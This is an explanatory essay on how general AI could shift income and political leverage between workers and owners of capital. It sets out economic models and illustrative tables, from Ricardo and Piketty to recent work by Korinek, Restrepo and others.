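# General AI and the balance of power: who gains when machines can do most work

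## How work, ownership and political power are connected

General AI, also called artificial general intelligence or AGI, means AI that can do all, or nearly all, of the economically valuable work that people can do. The AI systems of late 2026 do a growing part of that work but not nearly all of it. Economists, political scientists and AI researchers disagree about what would happen to ordinary people if machines could do the rest. The dispute is partly about income, since most households live mainly on wages, and partly about power. Employers and governments have long needed many people to run workshops, pay taxes, fight wars and staff offices, and that need has given people some leverage over them.

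### Wages, capital and who owns it

Economists divide an economy's income into income from labour and income from capital. Capital is everything productive that people own, such as machines, buildings, software and data centres. Compute, the computing power available to train and run AI, is a form of capital. A firm that replaces a clerk with an AI system stops paying a wage and instead pays whoever owns the chips and the software.

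The labour share is the part of an economy's income that goes to workers, and its level depends on who counts as a worker and what counts as pay. The International Labour Organization's series, as published in Our World in Data's *Labor share of gross domestic product (GDP)* (2026), includes wages and salaries, benefits in kind, employers' social contributions, and the part of self-employed people's income that pays for their work. Statisticians have to estimate that last part because, for example, a taxi driver who owns her cab earns a single sum for both her driving and the use of her car. A series that leaves out the self-employed gives a lower figure for the same country.

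A falling labour share need not make workers poorer if they also own the machines. The economist Wassily Leontief gave the example of a prosperous Iowa farm family in 1982. Fifty years earlier, the family had lived on what amounted to wages for a 75- or 80-hour week. By 1982 it worked far less, and its labour, valued at the going hourly wage, perhaps earned less too, but it lived much better because of the return on its equipment. Timothy Taylor, who quotes the passage in Conversable Economist's *Automation and Job Loss* (2016), points out that it omits the decline in farm work over the same half-century, from 25–30% of American workers to 2–3%, during which about nine in ten of the family's neighbours left the land. Those neighbours had to find other work, while the capital income went to the family that kept its farm.

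### Automation as a list of tasks

*Automation and New Tasks* (Acemoglu and Restrepo, 2019) treats production as a list of tasks, some done by people and some by machines. Automation moves tasks from people to machines, which the paper calls displacement. It also makes output cheaper, which can raise demand for the tasks that people still do. Separately, new tasks appear in which people have the advantage, and these bring labour back into production.

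A hypothetical firm inspects houses for buyers. It employs ten people on each of ten tasks and pays everyone $50,000 a year. It sells 50,000 reports a year at $150 each. Of its $7.5m revenue, $5m goes on wages and $2.5m on offices, vehicles and the owners' return, so the labour share is two-thirds.

Software then takes over four tasks: booking, measuring from photographs, drafting and invoicing. Forty people lose their jobs. The software costs $10 a report and replaces $40 of wages, so the cost of a report falls from $150 to $120. If rivals buy the same software, competition pushes the price down to match. If the lower price raises sales by half, the six remaining tasks need 90 people instead of 60. The firm also starts selling advice on insulation and checking the software's output, and it hires 20 people for these two jobs, which did not exist before. The advice brings in another $1.2m,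 of which $1m goes on the new wages.

| Stage | Workers | Revenue | Wages | Labour share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the software | 100 | $7.5m | $5.0m | 67% |
| Four tasks automated, price cut, same sales | 60 | $6.0m | $3.0m | 50% |
| Sales rise by half | 90 | $9.0m | $4.5m | 50% |
| Two new tasks | 110 | $10.2m | $5.5m | 54% |

The firm ends with more workers and a bigger wage bill than it started with, but labour's share of the income is still well below two-thirds. The number of jobs and labour's share can move in opposite directions, and people who argue about automation often have different measures in mind. The result also depends on the numbers chosen. If sales had risen by a tenth, the six old tasks would have employed 66 people, and sales would have to grow by two-thirds for those tasks to employ the original hundred. The 40 people who left may not be the ones the firm later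 hires, and pay may fall while they look for work. Acemoglu and Johnson (2024) argue in *Learning from Ricardo and Thompson* that automation raises wages only alongside new tasks or enough extra hiring in related work, and that wages are unlikely to rise where workers cannot push for a share.

Suppose that software can do all of a company's tasks, including new ones that arise, for less than a wage. The company can then meet higher sales by adding compute, without hiring more staff. *AGI and the Limits of Value Production*, a 2026 paper, argues that earlier machines left large areas of work to people or opened new ones that could absorb them, whereas AGI might do neither. The paper's model assumes that only human labour creates new value, which most economists reject, but this contrast does not depend on that assumption.

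Economists use the elasticity of substitution to measure how easily capital replaces labour. It is low for vans and drivers because neither can make deliveries without the other. A firm that keeps buying vans soon has more than its drivers can use, so drivers become scarce and their share of the income rises. If the vans drove themselves, the firm could keep buying them without hiring more drivers, and income would shift towards the vans' owners. Accumulating capital raises capital's share of income when the elasticity is above 1 and lowers it when the elasticity is below 1. General AI, if it were cheap enough, would raise the elasticity in nearly every line of work.

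The inspection firm also illustrates what economists call rent, which is income above what it takes to keep a resource in use. Rent usually comes from scarcity or market power. If no rival can get the software, the firm can go on charging $150 for a report that costs it $120, and collect an extra $1.5m a year on its original sales. David Ricardo's *On The Principles of Political Economy and Taxation* explains that the first user of a machine makes great profits for a time, but competition usually brings the price down to the cost of production. Customers then get the $1.5m. But if one company controls the software, it can charge nearly $40 a report for something that costs $10 to provide, and so take most of the money itself. With the same software, well-organised inspectors might win some of the money in wages, and a government might tax it.

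### What people can withhold

Leverage is the harm that people can do to an employer or ruler by withdrawing work, taxes, obedience or votes.

A strike gives workers power only if their employer needs their work. When nobody else can inspect a firm's products, its inspectors can stop its sales by walking out. If software can do the inspections, the firm loses almost nothing when they strike.

Citizens' power as taxpayers also depends largely on their work, because people without earnings have little tax to withhold. *Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* (2026) argues that governments facing mass unemployment would raise most of their money from AI capital and lose their reason to look after citizens, as some oil states have. The paper weakens its case by claiming that most citizens of Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman live in abject poverty, when Saudi Arabia and Oman are much richer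 than the average country. The Gulf monarchies better illustrate that a government can keep its citizens fairly comfortable without answering to them at elections.

Rulers need soldiers who will follow orders and officials who will carry out decisions, regardless of what private employers would pay for their time. Political scientists call the supporters whose loyalty a ruler must keep the "winning coalition". A country could automate every factory and still have a human army, which could refuse to fire on a crowd. Soldiers and officials would lose this leverage only if machines could also do the policing and paperwork, and rulers chose to use them.

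By law, an unemployed person's vote counts as much as a surgeon's. *The Digital Gorilla* (2026) lists voting, protest, civil disobedience, public opinion and jury nullification (acquitting someone because the jurors reject the law itself) as people's checks on the state. Nobody needs a job to do any of these. Still, an election removes a government only if officials count the ballots and the police and army accept the result. Voting therefore depends on the cooperation of people whom a ruler might one day replace with machines. How much it depends on them is much harder to settle than the same question about strikes.

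### Ricardo, Keynes and Leontief on machines

In 1819 Ricardo told Parliament that machinery did not reduce the demand for labour. Two years later he added a chapter to the third edition of his *Principles* to say that he had been wrong. He had assumed that whenever the income of owners rose, the total product that supports workers rose too. In his example, a capitalist spends £13,000 a year on wages and gets back food and other necessaries worth £15,000, making a £2,000 profit. If he has half his men build a machine for a year, he ends the year with £7,500 of necessaries and a machine worth £7,500, so he is no poorer. But after he takes his usual £2,000 profit, only £5,500 remains for the next year's wages, and employment falls by more than half.

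Accounts differ on what changed Ricardo's mind. MIT Stone Center's *Industrial Revolution and AI* (2026) credits the collapse of handloom weavers' wages, which he saw for himself. In Liberty Fund's *Editor's Intro to Principles of Political Economy*, Ricardo's editor, Piero Sraffa, traces the change more to reading and discussion. He draws on letters, Ricardo's notes on a book by Thomas Malthus, and a diarist's claim to have prompted the change with an objection over dinner. The two accounts are compatible, though Sraffa's is backed by documents.

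Ricardo's example of the machine is of limited use today because it requires total output to fall. In another case from the same chapter, a farmer replaces fifty of his hundred men with horses because the food he gave the men would yield more if fed to horses. Here output may rise even as demand for labour falls. This is close to what Krugman (2026), in *Technology, Capital and Skills*, calls capital-biased technological change, which can lower wages while it raises GDP, though he adds that economists still debate whether it happened in Ricardo's Britain. Ricardo did not want to discourage machines. He thought that inventions arrived gradually, that cheaper goods would let owners save and hire more, and that discouraging machines would drive capital abroad, where it would employ nobody at home. He also took for granted that "machinery cannot be worked without the assistance of men", which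 would no longer be true with general AI.

In *Economic Possibilities for our Grandchildren*, Keynes (1930) gave the worry about machines replacing workers its modern name, "technological unemployment". He defined it as unemployment that arises when people find ways to save labour faster than they find new uses for it. He thought it was "only a temporary phase of maladjustment". He predicted that within a century living standards in progressive countries would be four to eight times as high, and that a fifteen-hour week might be enough to satisfy people's wish to work. He worried about how people would fill their free time, but said little about who would own the machines.

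Leontief saw ownership and politics as central to the problem of machines replacing workers. His chapter in the National Research Council's *The Long-Term Impact of Technology on Employment and Unemployment* (1983; reposted by the website Fabius Maximus, 2015) compares workers with the horses that tractors replaced. Horses that lost their places on farms did not find other work, and cutting their oats would only have delayed the tractor. He argued that lower wages would likewise only delay the replacement of workers. But if horses had been able to vote, Congress might have paid to put all 20 million of them out to pasture. For people, he proposed shorter working hours and income from outside the labour market. Only half of his forecast has come true so far. Conversable Economist noted in 2016 that income inequality in the United States had climbed steadily since 1982, but unemployment had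 not.

### Four views of what general AI would do

There are four main positions on who will gain. *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (2026) reports that many economists expect AI to resemble earlier transitions such as the Industrial Revolution, so that human work keeps its value as new jobs replace old ones. It also reports that many AI researchers think AGI combined with robotics could quickly replace labour, in which case nearly all income would go to the owners of capital. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) summarises Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine's warning of an "intelligence curse", in which rulers and firms living on income from AI would have less reason to invest in people, much as governments living on oil are said to. A fourth group holds that political choices will decide who gains. *Artificial Intelligence as an Economic, Environmental,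 Geopolitical, and Social Transformation* (2026), for example, says the outcome depends on the institutions that govern infrastructure, markets and employment.

Someone can hold more than one of these positions. The economists who expect wages to survive disagree with the researchers who do not about whether human work will stay scarce. Two people can agree that wages will collapse and still disagree about whether political rights depend on usefulness, including whether people whose work is no longer needed would keep their votes and could use them to protect their livelihoods. Who captures the gains is a separate question, because AI could make an economy far richer while the rents go to a few software suppliers, to the governments that tax them, or abroad. An agreement to share the gains may also not last, because a firm or government that promises people an income while it needs their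 work and consent may later be free to stop paying.

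## The case that human work will keep its value

Some economists who expect people to go on earning a living accept that machines may one day do every job better than people, but argue that employers would still hire people. Others think that some necessary work will stay beyond machines for decades, or that customers will keep paying for work done by a person. AI that could nurse and teach as well as it writes software would weaken some of these arguments much more than others.

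### Comparative advantage

The economics writer Noah Smith makes the boldest argument, in Noahpinion's *Plentiful, high-paying jobs in the age of AI*. He imagines an amount of compute that can provide either a medical appointment worth $1,000 or electrical engineering worth $2,000. A human doctor's appointment is worth only $200. The AI is the better doctor, but using it for medicine would mean giving up $2,000 of engineering to get $1,000 of medicine. So the AI does the engineering and the human sees the patients. She has a comparative advantage in medicine because she gives up less by practising it than the AI would. Everyone has a comparative advantage in something, even people who are worse than the machines at every job.

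The argument holds only if compute stays scarce enough that its owners must choose between uses and, as Smith acknowledges, if people can live without competing against AI for the same resources. Horses had a comparative advantage in pulling things, but the land for their stables and the time spent on their care became worth more in other uses. People and data centres both need energy and land. If AI's owners bid up the price of energy far enough, a wage might not cover food. Smith thinks most governments would step in before that happened, and he favours laws limiting how much energy and land AI can take.

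Even with enough food and energy for everyone, comparative advantage does not determine the wage. Daniel Susskind makes this point in *What will remain for people to do*, and *On comparative advantage and AGI* adds that nothing guarantees as many jobs as there are people who want them. In Smith's example, if five appointments with the doctor do the work of one with the AI, nobody who can hire the AI will pay her more per appointment than a fifth of the price of the compute for one AI appointment. If that compute rents for $2,000, the ceiling is $400, which is more than her appointment is worth anyway. If it rented for $50, she could charge only $10. Restrepo (2025) derives a similar ceiling for all human work in *We Wont be Missed*.

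Smith replies that compute will not become cheap in this sense, because a richer society will keep finding more valuable uses for it. Some evidence supports him. In a 2026 conversation with the economists Alex Imas and Philip Trammell, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel noted that renting an H100, an Nvidia AI chip, cost more than it had three years earlier, even though better chips had since come out. But the doctor competes with the cost of an AI appointment, not the cost of a chip. If better software needs less chip time per patient, the ceiling on her pay can fall even while chip rents rise. Comparative advantage is therefore a good reason to expect that people will still find work, but it gives only weak support for expecting that work to pay well.

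### Spending on what stays expensive

When machines make something much cheaper, people may spend less on it in total and more on whatever is still expensive. This is part of the Baumol effect, named after the economist William Baumol. A school has to pay teachers roughly what they could earn elsewhere, even if each one teaches no more pupils than before, so schooling becomes more expensive compared with cars. Computers, by contrast, have become relatively cheaper. AI Frontiers' *How AI Could Benefit Workers, Even If It Displaces Most Jobs* points out that households spend many times more on housing, health care or restaurant meals than on computers, even though computers do an enormous amount of work.

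In an invented economy of 100 workers, half make goods and half provide care, such as nursing and teaching. Each worker produces one unit a year, which sells for a year's wage. Machines then take over goods production and cut the price of a unit to a hundredth of a year's wage, so the goods workers move into care. If buyers, who used to want equal amounts of the two, now want ten units of goods for each unit of care, they buy 1,000 units of goods for ten years' wages and 100 units of care for 100 years' wages. Workers receive everything spent on care, which is 91% of all spending.

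| Stage | Units of goods | Units of care | Wages as a share of income | What a wage buys (start = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People do both | 50 | 50 | 100% | 1 |
| Machines make the goods | 1,000 | 100 | 91% | 3.3 |
| Machines also provide care | 550 | 550 | 9% | 1 |

In the second stage, a wage buys a hundred times as many goods as before but no more care, which leaves workers about 3.3 times better off overall. The split of income depends on how buyers respond. If they had wanted 200 units of goods for each unit of care, two-thirds of spending would have gone to the machines' owners.

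In the last stage, the machines can produce 1,000 units of anything, including care, at the same cost as goods. The economy is three times as rich as in the second stage, but the nurse has lost her whole gain, because care was valuable only while machines could not provide it. Her year of work again buys what it bought at the start, as long as the land and energy she uses have not become more expensive.

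Past automation resembles the second stage. Imas notes in *What will be scarce?* that as American farms shed most of their workers, food became cheaper and people moved into factories and then services. Trammell told Patel that no product has yet been made entirely without people. Labour still earns about half the value of American computers and electronics across the whole supply chain. History therefore offers little guidance on the third stage.

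### Weak links

The space shuttle Challenger exploded in 1986 because its rubber seals, called O-rings, failed in the cold. Economists who write about weak links think much of production is like this, so that excellent work at most steps cannot make up for a bad or slow one. Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I*, work out how much the slow steps would hold back growth. Suppose machines could do, in unlimited amounts, all the work that now accounts for a share *s* of GDP, and nothing else changed. Output would be multiplied by

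(1 / (1 − *s*))^(σ / (1 − σ)),

where σ is the elasticity of substitution, here between one task and another instead of between capital and labour. Software is about 2% of American GDP. With σ at 0.3, the value they prefer, unlimited free software would raise GDP by less than 1%. Unlimited cognitive work, which they put at a third of GDP, would raise it by about 19%.

The formula is very sensitive to σ. When σ is 0.5, unlimited cognitive work raises output by 50%, and when it is 0.75, output more than triples. The calculation also holds every other kind of work at its present level, although some displaced office workers would presumably take it up. Still, the past gives the idea some support. Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026) quotes Charles Jones's observation that a desktop computer is about 100 million times as powerful as the best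 machines of the early 1970s. Average American income has still grown at about 2% a year over that time.

In the weak-link model, either workers or owners eventually receive almost all income. Capital's share falls to zero if machines can never do the last 3% of tasks, because people do the only work that is still scarce, but it rises to 100% if machines learn to do every task. When Jones and Tonetti fit the model to the history of American business, the two futures look the same for about 75 years. When they assume that all machines improve as fast as computers have, the two diverge before 2060. The historical data is shaky, because Jones and Tonetti measured past automation by asking ChatGPT which tasks machines had taken over and when. They estimate that machines in American business have improved 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people, but halving ChatGPT's figures cuts this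 to 0.1.

Weak links can protect wages for a long time, but general AI as this debate defines it would remove nearly all of them. Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, expects the large gains to come only after machines have taken over the vast majority of these links.

### Work that people want from people

Some customers care whether a singer is a person, even if a machine can do everything the singer does. Susskind gives the example of chess, where computers have become so strong that a human partner may not help them. Yet in 2022 the *New York Times* reported that the game was more popular than at any time since 1972. People enjoy watching other people test their limits. Susskind distinguishes such preferences from what he calls moral limits, where people believe that a human ought to make a decision. A better machine would not prove that belief wrong, though people might stop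 holding it.

Imas thinks that the preference extends well beyond performers, to nurses, teachers, therapists, childcare workers and waiters. He expects people to spend more on such services as they get richer, partly because they enjoy having what others cannot. In an experiment where people bid on art prints, being the only copy added 44% to the value of a print made by a person, but only 21% to the value of one made by AI. This is decent evidence about art but weaker evidence about nursing, where many patients may care more about getting well. These sectors employ nearly 50 million Americans, but most of their customers cannot yet choose a machine instead. Imas told Patel that nobody has collected the data needed to show which jobs customers would pay to keep human. He also accepts that labour's overall share may fall.

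*AI and the Human Condition*, by Ben Thompson of Stratechery, replies to an essay by Trammell and Patel that predicts extreme inequality once machines can replace workers. Thompson notices that they expect people to resent others' greater wealth even when nobody lacks anything. He argues that if people still care that much about status, they will also compete for partners and admiration, and robot-made goods that anyone can have will not impress anybody. This is a fair point, but it does not show how many people could live on the human work this competition would support.

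In Forethought's *Is labor a luxury in the long run?* (2026), Trammell shows that even a mild preference for human services could eventually send nearly all spending to workers, if people tired of machine-made goods as those piled up and the number of human performers stayed fixed. He doubts this will happen, because people keep inventing new things to want. He told Patel that a Mongolian economist in 1400 might have predicted that a rich society would have all the horses, yurts and yogurt it could use and spend the rest of its money on singers. Today, arts, entertainment and recreation make up 1.1% of American GDP, and wages in that sector make up less than 0.6%. People's time is also limited, and some would rather pay for a driverless taxi than ride with a human driver for free.

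Trammell's reply weakens the case for singers more than the case for nurses, who already account for a much larger share of spending. The argument that people prefer human workers is the only one here that doesn't depend on machines' weaknesses, so it would still hold with general AI. Nobody knows how much work that preference would support, and most of the pay might go to a few stars.

### Jobs that did not exist in 1940

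About six in ten jobs that people hold today did not exist in 1940, according to research by the economist David Autor and colleagues that Imas cites. A list of the 1940 jobs that machines could not take would have left out most of the work people do now. Ben Thompson offers his own trade, podcasting, as a recent example of a new kind of work.

The record is impressive, but general AI could do the new jobs too, unless customers wanted a person to do them. Autor does not treat the past as a guarantee either. *Beyond Job Displacement*, his 2026 paper with Neil Thompson, describes one future in which people move into new work as the value of different skills changes, and another in which machines make human expertise economically worthless.

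### A smaller share and a higher wage

Workers can also gain while labour's share of income falls. Hourly pay equals output per hour multiplied by labour's share. If an hour of work produces $100 and labour gets 60%, pay is $60. If automation raises output to $150 and cuts the share to 50%, pay rises to $75. If output rises only to $110 with the same cut in share, pay falls to $55.

Autor and Kausik (2026), in *Resolving the automation paradox*, proved a general version of this. Under certain mathematical conditions, wages peak at one labour share, which depends only on how much capital there is for each hour of work. Above that level, automation that lowers the share raises the average wage. They estimate that the United States and eleven other industrialised countries are above it. For the United States, they find that a 1% fall in the labour share raises wages by about 2.4%, and that the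 falling share accounted for 16% of real wage growth between 1954 and 2019. These numbers deserve some caution because the formula behind them uses the logarithm of capital per hour, which changes if capital is counted in thousands of dollars instead of dollars.

The proof also assumes competitive markets. If labour's share falls because a dominant firm keeps the savings from automation, Autor and Kausik expect wages to fall too. The result is about average wages, so it allows for large losses in particular jobs. It also does not cover a labour share of zero, where the formula gives a wage of zero. Albrecht (2026), in *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?*, argues that the share is unlikely to get that low, because either machines would have to be perfectly interchangeable with people in every task or capital would have to keep earning enough to attract savings however much of it there was. The first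 condition is more plausible for general AI than for any earlier machine.

Total wages depend as much on economic growth as on labour's share of income. At 5% a year, an economy grows to more than two and a half times its size in twenty years, so labour's share could drop from 60% to about 23% before total wages fell below their starting level. Marginal Revolution's *How Much Redistribution Will AI Require?* (2026) concludes that compensating the losers would be fairly easy with growth of 5% or more, and very difficult if labour's share collapsed while growth stayed ordinary. This argument is hard to combine with the one from weak links, which protect workers by keeping growth slow.

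### What strikes and taxes would still be worth

If human work stays scarce, workers and taxpayers keep their leverage. When machines make only the goods in the invented economy, wages are 91% of income, so a government has little else to tax. A strike by nurses would also do more harm than ever, because no quantity of cheap goods can replace them. Once machines provide care too, wages fall to 9% of income, and a hospital can respond to a strike by buying more machines. Autor and Neil Thompson make a similar distinction. They see the main challenge as helping people change jobs if expertise keeps its value, and as maintaining democracy if it doesn't.

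A good wage does not always bring leverage, though. If a hospital employs a doctor only because the compute that could replace her is being used elsewhere, her quitting can cost it no more than the price of renting that compute. Singers might earn a great deal and still be unable to threaten a government by refusing to sing. Electricians could stop a whole industry if they did the one job in it that machines could not. Even a small number of judges and army officers might have more leverage than any of these workers if the public insisted that people hold those posts.

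## The case that owners of capital will receive nearly all income

Most economists who expect owners of capital to receive nearly all income agree that people could still find work, and some expect wages to rise. But they all expect wages to shrink as a share of total income. Once machines can do all the work that growth depends on, income from capital can keep growing with the number of machines, while the number of people who can earn wages is limited.

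### The arithmetic of substitution

Economists often describe output with the constant-elasticity production function:

Y = [a × K^((σ − 1) / σ) + (1 − a) × L^((σ − 1) / σ)]^(σ / (σ − 1)).

Y is output, K is capital, L is labour, a is the weight on capital, and σ is the elasticity of substitution between capital and labour. If competition pays each worker and each machine what one more of them would add to output, the ratio of labour income to capital income is

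((1 − a) / a) × (K / L)^((1 − σ) / σ).

Suppose workers start with 60% of income, so the ratio of labour income to capital income is 1.5, and capital per worker then quadruples. If the elasticity is 0.5, the exponent is 1, so the ratio rises to 6 and labour's share rises to about 86%. If the elasticity is 2, the exponent is −½, so the ratio halves to 0.75 and labour's share falls to about 43%.

| Elasticity | Output (start = 100) | Labour share (start = 60%) | Change in wage |
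|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 143 | 86% | +104% |
| 1 | 174 | 60% | +74% |
| 2 | 196 | 43% | +40% |
| No limit (perfect substitutes) | 220 | 27% | 0% |

Wages do not fall in any row because, in this formula, extra capital either helps workers or leaves them unaffected. Wages can fall if people and AI have to share something else that is scarce. In *Automation and Aging in General Equilibrium* (2026), people and AI work with the same stock of ordinary equipment. More AI in that model cuts labour's share once the elasticity passes 1, but it cuts the wage only above about 3.

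Labour's share could also fall a long way without coming close to zero. For it to drop from 60% to 1%, capital per worker would have to grow about 150-fold if machines were perfect substitutes for labour, and about 22,000-fold if the elasticity of substitution were 2.

### Piketty's model and the evidence on the past

The economist Thomas Piketty popularized this arithmetic in *Capital in the Twenty-First Century*. *What's Wrong with Capital in the Twenty-First Century's Model?* (Raval 2019) sets out the model behind the book. If a country saves a fixed share of its income, the ratio of its capital to its annual output settles at that share divided by the growth rate. With saving of 12%, a fall in growth from 3% to 1% raises capital from four years' worth of output to twelve. If owners received 30% of income before the fall, they would then receive about 43% at an elasticity of 1.5, but 10%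 at an elasticity of 0.5.

Piketty put the elasticity of substitution between capital and labor at 1.3 to 1.6, because capital's share of income and the ratio of capital to income had fallen and risen together over the twentieth century. Raval calculates that this is equivalent to 1.7 to 2.1 on the definition most other researchers use, while the median estimate in the studies he collected is 0.54. One reason for the gap is that Piketty measured capital at market prices, so when house prices rise, a country seems to have more capital even if nobody has built anything. Rognlie (2014) also raised this problem in *A note on Piketty and diminishing returns to capital*.

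The lower estimates are also uncertain. Raval estimates an elasticity of 1.9 for American manufacturing from 1970 to 2010 if he assumes new technology favoured neither workers nor machines. If he allows for a steady bias toward one of them, his estimate falls to 0.56, with a margin of error from 0.05 to 1.07. Piketty (2015), in *About Capital in the Twenty-First Century*, says a high elasticity is "not my favored interpretation" of recent decades. He gives more weight to property prices and bargaining power, and adds that robots may matter later.

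Piketty's better-known claim is that a wider gap between the return on capital, r, and the growth rate, g, magnifies the wealth inequality caused by differences in families' luck, thrift and number of children. He explains that r > g does not make wealth unequal by itself. If capital earns 5% and the economy grows at 1%, a family that reinvests a fifth of its capital income keeps pace with the economy. In his simple simulations, widening the gap from two percentage points to three raises the richest 1%'s share of all wealth from roughly 20–30% to 50–60%. *The Piketty Transition* finds that inequality explodes as he described only if the elasticity is very close to the highest value its model allows.

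Trammell and Patel (2025), in *Capital in the 22nd Century*, conclude that Piketty was wrong about the past but is probably right about the future. In the past, owners who accumulated capital ended up with more than the available workers could use well, which lowered their own returns and raised wages. Trammell and Patel add that inventors have mostly tried to save labour, which suggests that labour was scarce. And if machines had already been able to expand production without more workers, each advance in technology should have permanently raised the growth rate, yet growth in the leading economies has been roughly steady for centuries.

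Historical estimates of the elasticity of substitution between capital and labor come from machines that needed human operators. They are strong evidence against Piketty's account of the past but weak evidence about general AI, because robots that build and run other robots would not run short of workers. *Simulating a Post-Automation Economy* (2026) notes that this elasticity may not be stable.

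### Wages that rise before they collapse

Korinek and Suh (2024), in *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, show how workers can stop being scarce even when all tasks depend on one another. Suppose an economy has 100 equally important tasks, people who can supply 100 units of work, and machines that can supply 1,000. When machines can do 80 of the tasks, each of those gets 12.5 units of machine work, and each of the other 20 gets five units of human work. Human work is scarcer per task, so it pays better.

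When machines can do 95 tasks, people would have 20 units for each of the five tasks left to them, about twice what the machines can give to each of theirs. Some people then compete with machines again, and pay falls to what a machine earns for the same work.

The switch comes at about 91 tasks. That point depends on machine capacity per worker, not on how easily one task can substitute for another. Weak links therefore protect wages only while machines are plentiful enough to keep workers scarce on the last tasks. In one of Korinek and Suh's examples, with this ratio of machines to people and an elasticity between tasks of 0.2, total wages rise until machines do about 80% of tasks, then fall by about 85%.

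Building more machines moves the switching point further away, so wages depend on how fast automation proceeds relative to investment. Korinek and Suh simulate four scenarios with different relative speeds.

| Scenario | Pace of automation | Wages |
|---|---|---|
| Business as usual | About 1% of the remaining tasks each year | Rise roughly in line with output, at about 2% a year |
| Baseline AGI | All tasks within 20 years | Rise slightly, then collapse before machines can do everything |
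| Aggressive AGI | All tasks within 5 years | Collapse after about 3 years |
| Bout of automation | Many tasks quickly, with a long tail left to people | Collapse, then start to recover around year 9 |

In the baseline scenario, wages collapse and then stay flat while the economy grows at 18% a year. Wages recover in the last scenario because of investment, as owners eventually build so many machines that the remaining human tasks become scarce again.

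These are illustrations rather than forecasts. The 20 and 5 years come from a guess that the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton made in May 2023. The results also change when Korinek and Suh add a resource in fixed supply, such as minerals, that earns 10% of income. Wages then peak after about ten years even under business as usual, and labour stops being scarce after 25.

### Restrepo's economy of compute

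Restrepo, whose ceiling on wages came up under comparative advantage, asks where such an economy ends up in the long run. He assumes that every kind of work eventually becomes possible with some finite amount of compute, and that the supply of compute grows without limit. Some jobs may still take an enormous amount of compute to automate. An AI therapist, for example, might need that much to make up for not being human.

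He then separates bottleneck work from supplementary work. Output cannot grow indefinitely unless bottleneck work grows too or becomes infinitely valuable, and his examples include producing energy, advancing science and keeping order. Supplementary work can stay fixed without holding back growth or becoming ever more expensive. He suggests hospitality, crafts and perhaps academic economics as examples.

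An invented economy of 100 boatbuilders shows how the model works. Every boat needs one design and one build, and a worker can finish one design or one build a year. AI needs one unit of compute to design a boat and three to build one, counting the energy its robots use.

| Stage | Units of compute | Boats a year | A worker's pay, in boats | Labour share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 0 | 50 | 0.5 | 100% |
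| AI can only design | 700 | 100 | 1 | 100% |
| AI can also build | 700 | 250 | 0.75 | 30% |
| Compute keeps growing | 9,700 | 2,500 | 0.75 | 3% |

In the second stage, all the workers build. They can finish only 100 boats, so 600 units of compute go unused and the workers receive all the income.

In the third stage, people still have a comparative advantage in building, because the AI gives up three designs for every boat it builds. But if the AI only designed, output would stay at 100 boats however much compute there was, so its owners do better by using it for both jobs. The same reasoning applies to any bottleneck. If only people do the work, it falls further behind everything else until it is worth using compute for it. People can still do this work too, but output no longer depends on how many of them there are.

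Four units of compute now make a boat, and a worker who builds one saves three units. The 100 workers are therefore worth 300 units of compute, and output is a quarter of the total, (700 + 300) / 4 = 250. People and compute used to depend on each other, and now their contributions simply add up. When all work is bottleneck work, Restrepo's general formula is

Y = A × (Q + H),

where Q is the economy's compute, H is the compute it would take to replace everyone's work, and A is the output from one unit of compute. A worker earns A times the compute needed to replace her, which here is three-quarters of a boat. The same ceiling holds for people in supplementary jobs that nobody has automated.

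Labour's share of income can therefore be no more than H / (Q + H). Restrepo estimates that a brain performs between 10^15 and 10^18 operations a second, so H for eight billion people is between 8 × 10^24 and 8 × 10^27. He puts Q, the total for the world's computers, at 10^21, from an estimate for early 2023. At that level, the limit on labour's share is above 99.9%, which is too high to be a meaningful constraint. The limit falls to 50% when computers match all human brains, which would take 13 to 23 doublings of computing power. It is below 1% when computers reach 10^30 operations a second, and Restrepo cites an estimate that they could eventually reach 10^54.

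The model therefore predicts a clear outcome, but the timing is very uncertain. The brain's compute is also only a stand-in for the compute that good software needs to do a person's most demanding work. If software needs much less, the limit will start to matter sooner.

Average wages still rise in this model, even as labour's share of income goes to zero. The boatbuilders earn half a boat each before AI and three-quarters of a boat after it. To prove the general result, Restrepo imagines sending a few workers to a zone without AI, where they would produce what workers earned before AI. If markets already use everyone as productively as possible, moving them cannot raise total output, so they must already add at least that much where they are. The proof fails if something else is scarce, because the zone would have to compete with data centres for land and energy.

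Thompson, Lashkari and Maghzian (2025), in *Discussion*, doubt that workers would gain, because the change will start from today's partly automated economy rather than one without AI. In the example, a worker who earned a whole boat when AI could only design boats loses a quarter of her pay when AI learns to build them. Restrepo's own account of the transition allows for such losses. Wages adjust gradually if compute is the constraint, but if software is the constraint, wages can drop suddenly when AI learns the last task that only a particular group of workers could do. Thompson and colleagues also point out that AI's owners might gain enough political power to pay workers less than they contribute.

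They also question the assumption that compute will keep growing. The performance per dollar of ordinary processors improved by 48% a year in 1994–2004 but by 8% a year in 2008–2013, although the chips used for AI kept improving for longer.

They make Restrepo's conclusion easier to reach in one way. AI only has to do enough work for output to keep growing, even if it never replaces athletes or others whose work matters because a person does it.

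### Who owns the machines

If nearly all income came from capital, incomes would become about as unequal as ownership. Economists measure inequality with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 when everyone has the same amount and 1 when one person has everything. Trammell and Patel put it at 0.42 for American incomes before redistribution and 0.75 for American wealth. The highest national figure for income on record is 0.63, in South Africa in 2014.

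Even a Gini coefficient of 0.75 may be too low, because different people own different kinds of capital. The richest 1% of American households own 54% of the public shares that households hold, and the poorer half own 1%. Trammell and Patel put the Gini coefficient for shares at well over 0.9.

The poorer half of Americans hold about half of their assets in real estate, usually their own homes. A cheap house isn't used to make chips or robots. Its value comes mostly from the building, which wears out, or from being near other people, and very little comes from the land itself. The price of the median American house would buy more than 400 acres of pasture in Montana. Owning a home would still save a family from paying rent, but would give it little share in the growth.

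Many of the fastest-growing firms are closed to ordinary investors. Private firms' share of American corporate capital rose from 8% in 2000 to 19% in 2025. More of firms' value now lies in technology that outsiders find hard to assess and that firms prefer not to disclose. Only large investors can send experts to examine it. Trammell and Patel concede that AI might make such firms easier to value or small savings easier to pool, but they doubt that the gap in returns between large and small investors would close completely.

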